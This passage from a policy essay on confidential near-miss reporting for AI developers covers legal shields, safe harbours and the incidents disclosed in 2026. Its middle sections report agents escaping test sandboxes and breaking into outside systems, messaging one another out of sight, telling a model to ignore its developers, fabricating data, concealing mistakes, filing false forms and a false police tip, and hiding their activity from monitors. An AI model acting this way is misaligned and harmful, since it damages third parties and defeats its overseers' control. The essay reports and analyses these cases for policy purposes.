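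Axios first reported the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). It learned from a person familiar with the investigation that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026).

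The request for marketing materials suggests one way the FTC could use a near-miss record. If a developer had advertised that its agents could not leave their test environment, an internal record of an agent trying to leave would help show the advertisement was deceptive.

The subpoenas give developers a reason to write less down. A company cannot legally destroy documents that an agency has demanded, but its engineers can discuss the next near-miss by phone or leave the written account to a lawyer. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI has done either.

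The effect on reporting is less clear. If the FTC can obtain a company's internal account of a blocked login, sending a similar account to a receiving body adds little risk from the FTC. The FTC's investigation also showed that companies can face scrutiny even if they stay silent about incidents. But the agency reportedly also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations, which the reports do not name. A body holding near-miss accounts from several developers would be an obvious recipient.

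### What other industries' laws protect

Congress has closed some of these routes for hospitals, cybersecurity and aviation, but each law leaves gaps.

| | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Voluntary aviation data, 49 U.S.C. § 40123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation | Technical signs of attacks, and defensive measures | Safety information given voluntarily to the FAA |
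| Lawsuits | Plaintiffs cannot obtain or use the material, with few exceptions | Nobody can sue over the sharing itself, but victims can sue over the breach | No bar on obtaining the airline's own copy |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt if the FAA finds that disclosure would discourage reporting |
| Main exceptions | Original records; evidence of a crime, after a judge's private review | Sharing that does not meet the act's conditions; use against specified crimes | Correcting a safety problem; criminal investigations |

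The 2005 act gives the strongest protection. Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose and records it in the patient's chart. The hospital then sends its patient safety organisation an analysis of why it happened. If the patient sues, her lawyer can obtain the chart and question the nurse under oath, but cannot obtain the analysis. The hospital cannot hide the chart by sending the organisation a copy.

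Courts have had to decide which documents count as original records. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of harmful medical incidents. A hospital argued that the 2005 act overrode that right for incident reports it had placed in its patient safety system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court rejected the argument because state law already required hospitals to keep those reports. If an AI law followed the same principle, a developer could not protect incident reports that California or the EU required, but it could still protect near-miss reports because no current AI law requires them.

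The aviation law mainly restricts the FAA and agencies that receive information from it. It does not address what a court may demand from an airline, and judges have disagreed on that question. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for pilots' reports to an airline's voluntary safety programme. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused to recognise such a privilege because Congress had not created one. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty under a law that covered only the receiving body's copy of a report.

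The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats with one another and with the government. It also exempts that sharing from antitrust law, which matters to AI developers because they are rivals. The act limits how regulators can use what companies share, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Companies also keep legal privilege over their lawyers' work when they share it under the act, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

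Some AI near-misses could already fit the act's definitions. The address an agent tried to reach, or the method it used to get around a filter, looks much like a technical sign of an attack. Other developers would most want to read why the model behaved that way and why staff ignored an earlier warning, but an account of those things fits the definitions less well.

### A protection that keeps expiring

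Congress gave the 2015 act a ten-year limit, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advised companies to prepare for another lapse. The act did lapse again for a few days, until President Trump signed an extension on 3 February that runs to 30 September 2026. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the extension applied retroactively from the original expiry, but a company deciding whether to share information in October 2025 could not have known that it would.

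A further stopgap moved the act's expiry date to 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle is that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, which has little to do with cybersecurity (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would again extend the act briefly (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

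Information that companies shared while the act was in force stays protected after it expires. An AI law would need a similar clause, since a near-miss report could become useful to a plaintiff years after the developer filed it.

The 2025 lapse is also a rough test of whether legal protection matters, because companies should have shared much less that autumn if fear of lawsuits were the main obstacle to sharing. The security chief of Health-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for health care, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. Computer Weekly also described the effect as apparently limited.

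This is weak evidence about AI near-misses. The lapse lasted only six weeks, companies may have expected Congress to renew the act, and most of what an ISAC's members share concerns outside attackers. It does suggest that companies used to sharing will keep sharing for a while without full protection. But at one point while the act was in force, hardly any participants in the government's automated system shared indicators, so protection alone did not create the habit of sharing.

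### What the SAFE draft leaves open

The SAFE draft offers developers none of these protections. It states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", as quoted in *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, a commentary by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. TinyFish points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same records that SAFE asks members to preserve.

SAFE could hardly have promised more, because a private organisation cannot waive a regulator's powers or a victim's right to sue. The clause is also useful, because without it a member might treat a report to SAFE as a substitute for telling its customers.

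SAFE would itself require members to tell people who might sue about some events. Members would have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data. Victims should certainly hear about an intrusion, but for a blocked login, the draft would need to specify whether the owner of the targeted database counts as affected. If so, the developer would have to tell someone who might sue before the confidential report is due.

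SAFE has some control over what it keeps. According to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026), the draft lists de-identification as a principle but does not yet implement it. If SAFE destroyed identifying details after analysing a report, as NASA does, a subpoena to SAFE would produce much less, but the developer's records would remain open to discovery.

### Safe harbours and the objection that they protect negligence

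A narrow safe harbour keeps the report out of court but lets a victim sue over the event using other evidence. A broad one prevents the lawsuit or the fine. Both Kara's brief and the scheme by Kolt and colleagues include some form of safe harbour.

Who makes the promise matters as much as how much it covers. The White House has advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months, but that advice does not bind a state attorney general or a jury in a private lawsuit. The states that subpoenaed OpenAI in June could still have done so. Only Congress could protect a developer across the country, and even a federal law would not bind European regulators.

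Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* describes a safe harbour that needs no legislation. Developers would promise not to take legal action against outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith and follow the company's rules. Many researchers do not report what they find, or tell only one of several affected companies. The promise would protect those researchers, not the developer. It would make outsiders more likely to discover a problem that a developer had kept quiet, but it would rarely reveal a blocked login in an internal test.

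The main objection to protecting developers is that careless ones would benefit most. A company could leave real passwords on its test machines three times, report each near-miss and fix nothing. If a fourth agent then used the passwords to get in and destroy a customer's records, a broad safe harbour might prevent the customer from showing that the company had known about the problem. The threat of damages is one of the few things that make a careless developer spend money on safety, and a safe harbour would weaken it.

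The usual answer is to protect the report but not the underlying facts, as the 2005 act does. The customer could still obtain the logs and question the engineers, so she would be no worse off than if the company had never reported. This is a good answer in medicine, where staff have to keep a chart to treat the patient. It is weaker for AI, because a developer largely decides what its systems record and how long it keeps the logs. A law that protected reports would also have to make developers preserve the logs, or the facts could disappear while the report stayed secret.

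This answer protects the developer only partly. The logs would show what the agent did, and emails might show who had warned about the passwords. Only the developer's own explanation of its mistakes stays secret. That may make the explanation more candid, but it would not reassure a developer whose logs are damning on their own.

Another common answer is to exclude crimes, recklessness and actual harm from the promise. The exclusion for crimes should depend on what people at the company intended. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it is a crime to intentionally try to get into a computer without permission. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent that does this, and if nobody at the developer intended it, there was probably no crime. But a cautious lawyer might still advise against reporting an attempted break-in to a body that passes crimes to the Justice Department, as NASA does. Under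 SAFE's draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to Axios. That is compatible with an exclusion based on intent, because a company can be required to report an accident and still deserve protection for it.

Recklessness is harder to exclude, because the best evidence of it may be in the company's earlier reports. A court could not tell that leaving a fourth password behind was reckless without learning about the first three. For crimes, the 2005 act lets a judge read the protected material privately and release it only if it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere. An AI law could use the same procedure for recklessness. Honest companies would then face some risk of a penalty each time they reported a repeated problem, but they could reduce that risk by fixing the problem the first time.

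The exclusion for harm affects a near-miss system the least, since a near-miss causes no harm. But a developer might report a blocked login in good faith and learn a month later that the agent had also got in by another route. If the protection then ended, the company's report would amount to a confession. It would be fairer to let victims sue over the harm while keeping the original report out of evidence.

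Lawmakers could also make protection depend on how quickly a developer reports and whether it fixes the problem. A deadline is easy to check. A repair condition would deny protection to a developer that reports three times and fixes nothing, but developers would have to decide whether to report before knowing whether officials will accept the repair.

Doubt about whether officials will accept a repair can make silence cheaper than reporting. In the earlier example, better protection cut the chance of a report getting out from 10% to 2%, which made reporting cheaper. But the developer might expect to lose that extra protection if officials rejected its repair. If it thought rejection was as likely as acceptance, the chance of the report getting out would rise to 6%, and reporting would cost $6.5 million, against $6.2 million for silence. If it put the chance of rejection at one in four, reporting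 would cost $4.5 million and still be cheaper.

Lawmakers could avoid the problem by protecting the report permanently once the developer files it on time, and setting a separate penalty for failing to make the repair. The developer would then know when it filed that the protection would last. But another body would have to inspect the repair and impose the penalty, because the receiving body would have no power to punish.

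## What frontier AI developers disclosed in 2026

With no confidential body to report to, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own agents' misbehaviour between July and October 2026. They had almost none of the legal protection just described. These accounts are the most direct evidence of what AI developers will admit, though most describe incidents rather than near-misses.

### The Hugging Face breach

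In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they reached the internet and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, through its own monitoring. On 16 July, it reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model the agents ran on. It had also told law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

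On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about agents tampering with OpenAI's infrastructure. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

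In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already found, contained and announced the intrusion, as the statement partly acknowledged. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives pressed for more detail and that OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

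### The warnings OpenAI missed

The technical report is unusually frank about what happened before the breach:

- **8 May:** An agent in training tried to reach the internet through an internal software service and failed.
- **Late May:** Other agents succeeded. They also used the service to leave messages for one another. An internal team noticed some of this.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test.
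- **5 July:** After the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, removed the credentials the agents had used and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

The failed attempt on 8 May closely resembles the blocked login in the earlier example. By 5 July the agents had defeated a control, so OpenAI already had an incident, though it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

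Like many hospital staff, the staff in this account saw parts of the problem but did not recognise how serious it was. Nothing suggests that they kept quiet for fear of a penalty. A promise of no punishment would probably not have led to a report in June, but a list of reportable events might have, if it had included agents in separate tests exchanging messages. OpenAI now plans to specify which behaviours staff must escalate, and how urgently.

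OpenAI made one prompt report. On 6 July it told JFrog, which makes the software behind the internal service, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have an established way to receive such reports, and OpenAI used it within a day. It had no similar way to report how the agents had behaved, which other developers had more reason to know about.

### What others found when they searched

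OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April.

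Anthropic told the models it was testing that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The cause was partly a coincidence. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers had invented a company name for the exercise that matched a real web address.

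Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the first day of the review. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, which might never have come to light without Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic also urged other developers to search their own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search found four cases, all in tests built by the same partner. Other developers that use outside companies to build their tests could learn from that pattern.

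The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own that month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet since 25 July, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade volunteers to accept malicious code into a public software project, and one of the volunteers refused.

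AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and published its report on 4 August. It found no evidence of real-world harm, so under Wei and Heim's definition the attempt on the software project was a near-miss. But AISI has no customers or share price to protect, and its job is to publicise such risks, so its openness is weak evidence of what a company would do.

### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

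On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

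Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. If so, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer knowingly keeping an event from the public. That same summer, OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach, which was already public knowledge.

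In OpenAI's partial defence, it had no clear rule to follow. The wiki episode does not fit neatly into the categories of the EU code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, and OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards. But a company can see without a formal standard that others might want to know about thousands of unwanted posts on a stranger's website. The episode suggests that developers may stay silent by default when the rules are unclear and nobody asks.

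### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for AI systems failing to follow human values and safety goals. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer.

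OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much a case matters. It may publish a first notice before the investigation ends, though legal and security obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers the following month may have made employees less inclined to appeal.

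The framework came with six cases:

1. An unreleased model added unauthorised instructions to its own summaries of its work, including some to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data during training.
3. A model used a leaked access key while looking for earnings figures. When it still could not find them, it made them up.
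4. Models uploaded data to public file-hosting services without asking the user, in October 2025 and January 2026.
5. Models in separate training runs used an internal service to exchange requests and answers.
6. Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, although their instructions allowed only local files.

OpenAI disclosed six new model incidents and posted a report on each to a public page. The reports describe what the model did and sometimes how often it did so. All six incidents involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026).

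These reports are the best evidence from 2026 that firms will report near-misses. The first two cases happened during training and had no obvious outside victim. No regulator had demanded the reports, and OpenAI published them under its own name without a promise of immunity. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Axios that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because it thought it was important to share what it was learning.

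But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and published them 11 days after admitting that it had kept quiet about the wiki. The fifth case resembles the message board OpenAI had already described in August. The oldest case was about 11 months old, because the six-day target starts only when somebody notices an event and flags it.

The framework is weakest for the kind of event that led to it. Complex cases involving outsiders generally go on the slowest track, for which OpenAI set no comparable target. The Hugging Face breach and the wiki episode would probably have gone on that track.

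### Visa forms and a false police tip

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Anthropic published accounts of similar events on 9 October.

Anthropic's report grouped the behaviour into four categories, including submitting forms that Claude should not have submitted and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic withheld the names of those affected because some had asked it to, but said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

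In one group of tests, Claude submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, one in May and 19 in August. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that the agents used the real site after practice versions failed to load. The government had not processed any of the applications when the problem was discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

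On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came across a page about an unsolved murder and used a police form to claim that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

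The Philadelphia police flagged a false homicide tip from Anthropic's Claude model as spam and never investigated it, but they still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September. It then turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

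The police complaint shows why a developer might hesitate to disclose even a harmless event. The tip did no damage and Anthropic had no legal duty to report it, but the disclosure brought the company public criticism and helped prompt a White House demand aimed at the whole industry. A confidential report to a receiving body would have avoided some of this reaction, though Anthropic would still have needed to tell the police.

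Targets can sometimes notice a near-miss themselves. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, published by the research group Epoch AI, describes three events in October during an outside alignment test involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but did not reach any private data. Because Epoch AI published its own account, the public did not have to rely only on the organisation running the test.

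### What prompted each disclosure

The table lists the dates of the main cases. A dash marks a missing date, and dates are in 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When it told those affected | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | The victim had already announced the attack |
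| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one | A rival's disclosure |
| Agents in AISI's tests target real people | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | The tester's own choice |
| OpenAI agents fill a wiki | By August | By August | — | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI's six cases | From October 2025 | — | — | Its own choice, after criticism over the wiki |
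| Claude submits visa forms | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | Its own choice, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI |
| Claude sends a false police tip | 18 July | Late September | By 9 October | Its own choice, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI |

Outsiders forced OpenAI's two most embarrassing disclosures. OpenAI quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, but it had little choice because the victim's evidence already pointed to an OpenAI server. The chance of outside discovery (*q* in the decision rule described earlier) was close to 100%. OpenAI may have thought that chance was low for the wiki, because hardly anyone visited the site.

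Anthropic's July disclosure is harder for sceptics to explain, because the victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed the incidents. But Anthropic had to tell them so that they could secure their systems, and any of them could then have gone public. Anthropic also stood to gain, because being open right after a rival's worse failure can improve a company's reputation, which raises *b*, its benefit from reporting. Its account lists four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

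A confidential body could not offer that public credit, so it might lack some of the incentives that led developers to disclose in 2026. But confidentiality would also spare them the kind of criticism Anthropic received over the police tip. The 2026 cases do not show which effect would be larger, because no developer could choose between public disclosure and confidential reporting.

The later disclosures came more easily. After OpenAI described its agents' contact with government websites, Anthropic's account of its own agents' contact was less shocking, and the press could compare the two. This fits the earlier finding that companies corrected their published earnings more readily under informal pressure from others in their industry. It also suggests that getting the first company to report may be the hardest part.

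### What the public cases leave out

The published cases are a small and unusual sample of what happened. In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known" (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*). If the public had read about a few dozen of at least 20,000 episodes, it knew about well under 1% of them.

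That figure is not a true capture rate, because many of the episodes may be duplicates, false alarms or too trivial to report, and the companies may publish more as they finish their reviews. But nobody outside the companies can judge whether the published cases are typical, or whether a worse one is still under review.

Near-misses are especially hard to find in the public record. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities" but describes only some of them. The public would probably never have heard about the failed attempt on 8 May if OpenAI had not been explaining a breach that happened two months later.

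The cases also come mainly from two developers, so they do not show whether Google, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese companies had similar events, or how openly those companies dealt with them. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose and might look safer than Anthropic, which searched and found something.

### Delays in noticing

Once OpenAI and Anthropic understood what had happened in July, they told those affected within days, but noticing took much longer. Anthropic discovered the earliest of its intrusions at least 12 weeks after it happened, and the false police tip after about ten weeks. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face breach within a week, but this was eight weeks after a team had first seen agents getting onto the internet without permission.

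Developers also find only the incidents they look for. Claude sent the police tip five days before Anthropic began its July review, which checked hacking tests for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have. Claude was supposed to be browsing the web when it sent the tip, so the review would not have been designed to catch it. Anthropic could therefore have been honest in July and still have left the tip out.

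Incidents may get harder to detect if agents hide what they do. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code in the AISI case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI caught it through general security monitoring, which was not built to watch the test as it ran.

SAFE's deadline of four business days, like California's deadline, would do little unless developers also had to monitor their agents. A body receiving reports could ask each developer what share of its test runs it had searched, how it searched them, and how long after the runs it did so. Those answers would help the body interpret a low number of reports.

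### An independent count from embedded assessors

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders positions where they could check reports against agent logs, as hospital researchers had checked reports against patients' records.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have roughly the same access as its own staff, an arrangement it compared to that of examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company on agreed topics. Neither arrangement commits the assessors to counting near-misses, but counting them would be a natural use of their access.

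Suppose a developer ran a million tests in a year and reported 300 near-misses to a receiving body. An assessor picks 10,000 of the tests at random, reads the logs and finds 20 events that meet the body's definition. That suggests about 2,000 near-misses in all, of which the developer reported 15%. Allowing for sampling error, the true share reported is probably between 10% and 25%. This estimate is rough but would be far better than anything now available.

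Random sampling works less well for rare events. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in only six of 141,006 runs. An assessor who read a random 10,000 of those runs would have had about a 64% chance of seeing none of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For the most serious events, assessors would need to search every log automatically and then check the flagged runs. They would also need to run their own search, because the developer's would miss the same events again.

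A developer can limit what outside investigators examine, as OpenAI did in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to METR (2026), OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July. Those dates excluded the warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's handling of the incident was also out of scope, so the investigators could not examine why staff had failed to act on earlier alerts. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

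Anthropic gave METR more access when it agreed to an investigation of its own incidents. METR could read transcripts from outside the period in question, and employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension.

The embedded assessors have fairly strong rights to publish. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports but can insist on narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less freedom. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These limits should matter less for a count than for a detailed account of an incident, since a sentence like "the company reported 15% of its near-misses" reveals no trade secrets. A bigger problem is that the developer has control over the scope and could leave the comparison off the list of agreed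 topics.

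## Whether a handful of AI developers can report dangerous capabilities in confidence

When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, the sender is hard to identify because thousands of pilots could have written it. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so removing a developer's name hides much less. Some of the most important AI reports would also describe what a model can do, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Aviation's reporting system offers little guidance on how to handle such reports.

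### Guessing who sent a report

Suppose six developers report to the same body, and it publishes an account of an agent that found a leftover password and tried to log in to a customer's database. A reader with no other information has a one in six chance of guessing which developer sent the report. If only two of the six run the kind of agent described, the chance rises to one in two. If one of those two runs four times as many such agents as the other, and each agent is equally likely to misbehave, a reader who picks the larger operator has an 80% chance of being right.

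Rivals can guess who sent a report more easily than the public can, because each knows that it did not send it. With six members, a rival starts with a one in five chance of guessing correctly. If only two companies run the kind of agent described in the report, the one that didn't send it knows that the other did.

A journalist could also ask all six companies whether they filed a particular report. If five deny it and one declines to comment, that one probably filed it. There are too many airline pilots to identify one this way. The companies could agree never to confirm or deny a report, but one wrongly suspected of a serious failure would be tempted to break that agreement.

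Repeated reports make it even easier to guess which developer sent them. If one report fits developers A, B and C, and another that is clearly about the same test system fits only C and D, both came from C.

### Ways to hide the source

The body could delay publication so that readers cannot connect a report with a recent product launch, but other developers would run the same risk in the meantime. Anthropic found its own incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement in July 2026. If Anthropic had instead learned of the problem from a body that waited six months, it would not have started looking until January 2027.

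The body could also pool reports, publishing a type of failure only after at least three developers have reported it. Suppose each of the six has a 20% chance of reporting a given type in a year, independently of the others. There is about a 74% chance that at least one reports it, but only about a 10% chance that at least three do. The body would therefore publish about 13% of the types it had heard about that year. It would hold back any failure that only one developer had seen, which is the kind the others are least likely to know about.

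Describing the type of failure without describing the model works better for the leftover password. To check their own machines, other developers need to know only that an agent found a real password on a test machine and tried to use it. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that incident reports describe the hazardous use but omit the model's design, training methods, data and computing power. Such reports would be less useful if the failure came from the training, for example because the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any route.

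Kolt and colleagues would remove the developer's name mainly from the versions of a report that go to rivals and outside experts. Government agencies that could keep the information secure would receive the name. An agency could then ask the developer follow-up questions, but the developer would have to trust the agency.

Recruiting more companies would also make it harder to guess who sent a report. Many businesses run agents, and any of them could leave a password on a test machine. But if a report describes something that only the most advanced models can do, adding small companies to the body would not hide the sender.

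### Reporting what a model can do

Suppose a developer tests whether its models can break into mock company networks. Last year's model got into 3 of 20, and the new one gets into 14. The developer has learned that someone who misused the new model could do serious damage. But this is neither an incident nor a near-miss, because no agent has tried to leave the test and no safeguard has failed.

Kolt and colleagues list dangerous capabilities separately from near-misses. Their examples in cybersecurity include a model's ability to find software flaws, write malware and copy itself. In biology, they would have developers report how much more a model helps with dangerous work than existing non-AI methods do.

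A developer has more control over this kind of finding than over an event, because it designs the test, chooses the model's tools and decides how long the model may keep trying. In a less demanding test, the new model might have got into only 6 of the 20 networks, and a developer that expected a high score to cause trouble could choose that test. It would also be impossible to calculate a capture rate, because there is no fixed number of capabilities to count.

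In another respect, capabilities are easier to check. The only evidence of a blocked login may be a log that the developer controls, but a capability stays in the model, and anyone with enough access can test for it again. Chris Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex hacking exercise built by the UK AI Security Institute (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A developer therefore cannot count on hiding a released model's capabilities for long, though it can hide those of a model that it uses only internally.

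Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argued that recent capabilities should not have been a surprise. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. By then, most leading models scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos reached 93%. If rivals can forecast capabilities this well, they may learn less from a report than the developer fears, although they can't learn from a forecast which company reached a capability first or how.

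Lessons from a capability report are harder to share than lessons from a near-miss. NASA can warn every pilot about a misleading chart. But if a model helps people make a pathogen, describing which questions it answers could help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues warn that malicious actors could intercept such reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. They suggest that a developer might tell only some of the participating agencies. Accascina's rule for near-misses, "reports confidential, lessons public", would therefore often be unsafe for capabilities.

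### The fear that a report will stop a model

A developer may also fear that the government will delay or block a model once it learns what the model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block the release of a frontier model, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a well-defined process so that they are not arbitrary or secretive, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

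Amodei also suggested a waiting period during which a developer could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Under this rule, the jump from 3 networks to 14 could prevent the developer from using its best model for research for two or three months.

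Companies take delays of that length seriously. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A 90-day wait would be about twice that six-week minimum.

Suppose a developer expected such a wait to cost it $1 billion and thought that reporting would raise the chance of one by five percentage points. Reporting would then cost it an expected $50 million, almost five times the $10.5 million in the starting case of the earlier near-miss example. These figures are invented, and the true loss may be smaller. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.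 But that estimate covers only technical progress, and a blocked release would also cost the company sales.

A promise of no penalty does not remove a firm's fear that a government will hold back its model, because holding back a dangerous model is not a punishment. The FAA can agree not to use a pilot's report against her and still expect her to fly more carefully, but a government could hardly agree to ignore evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons.

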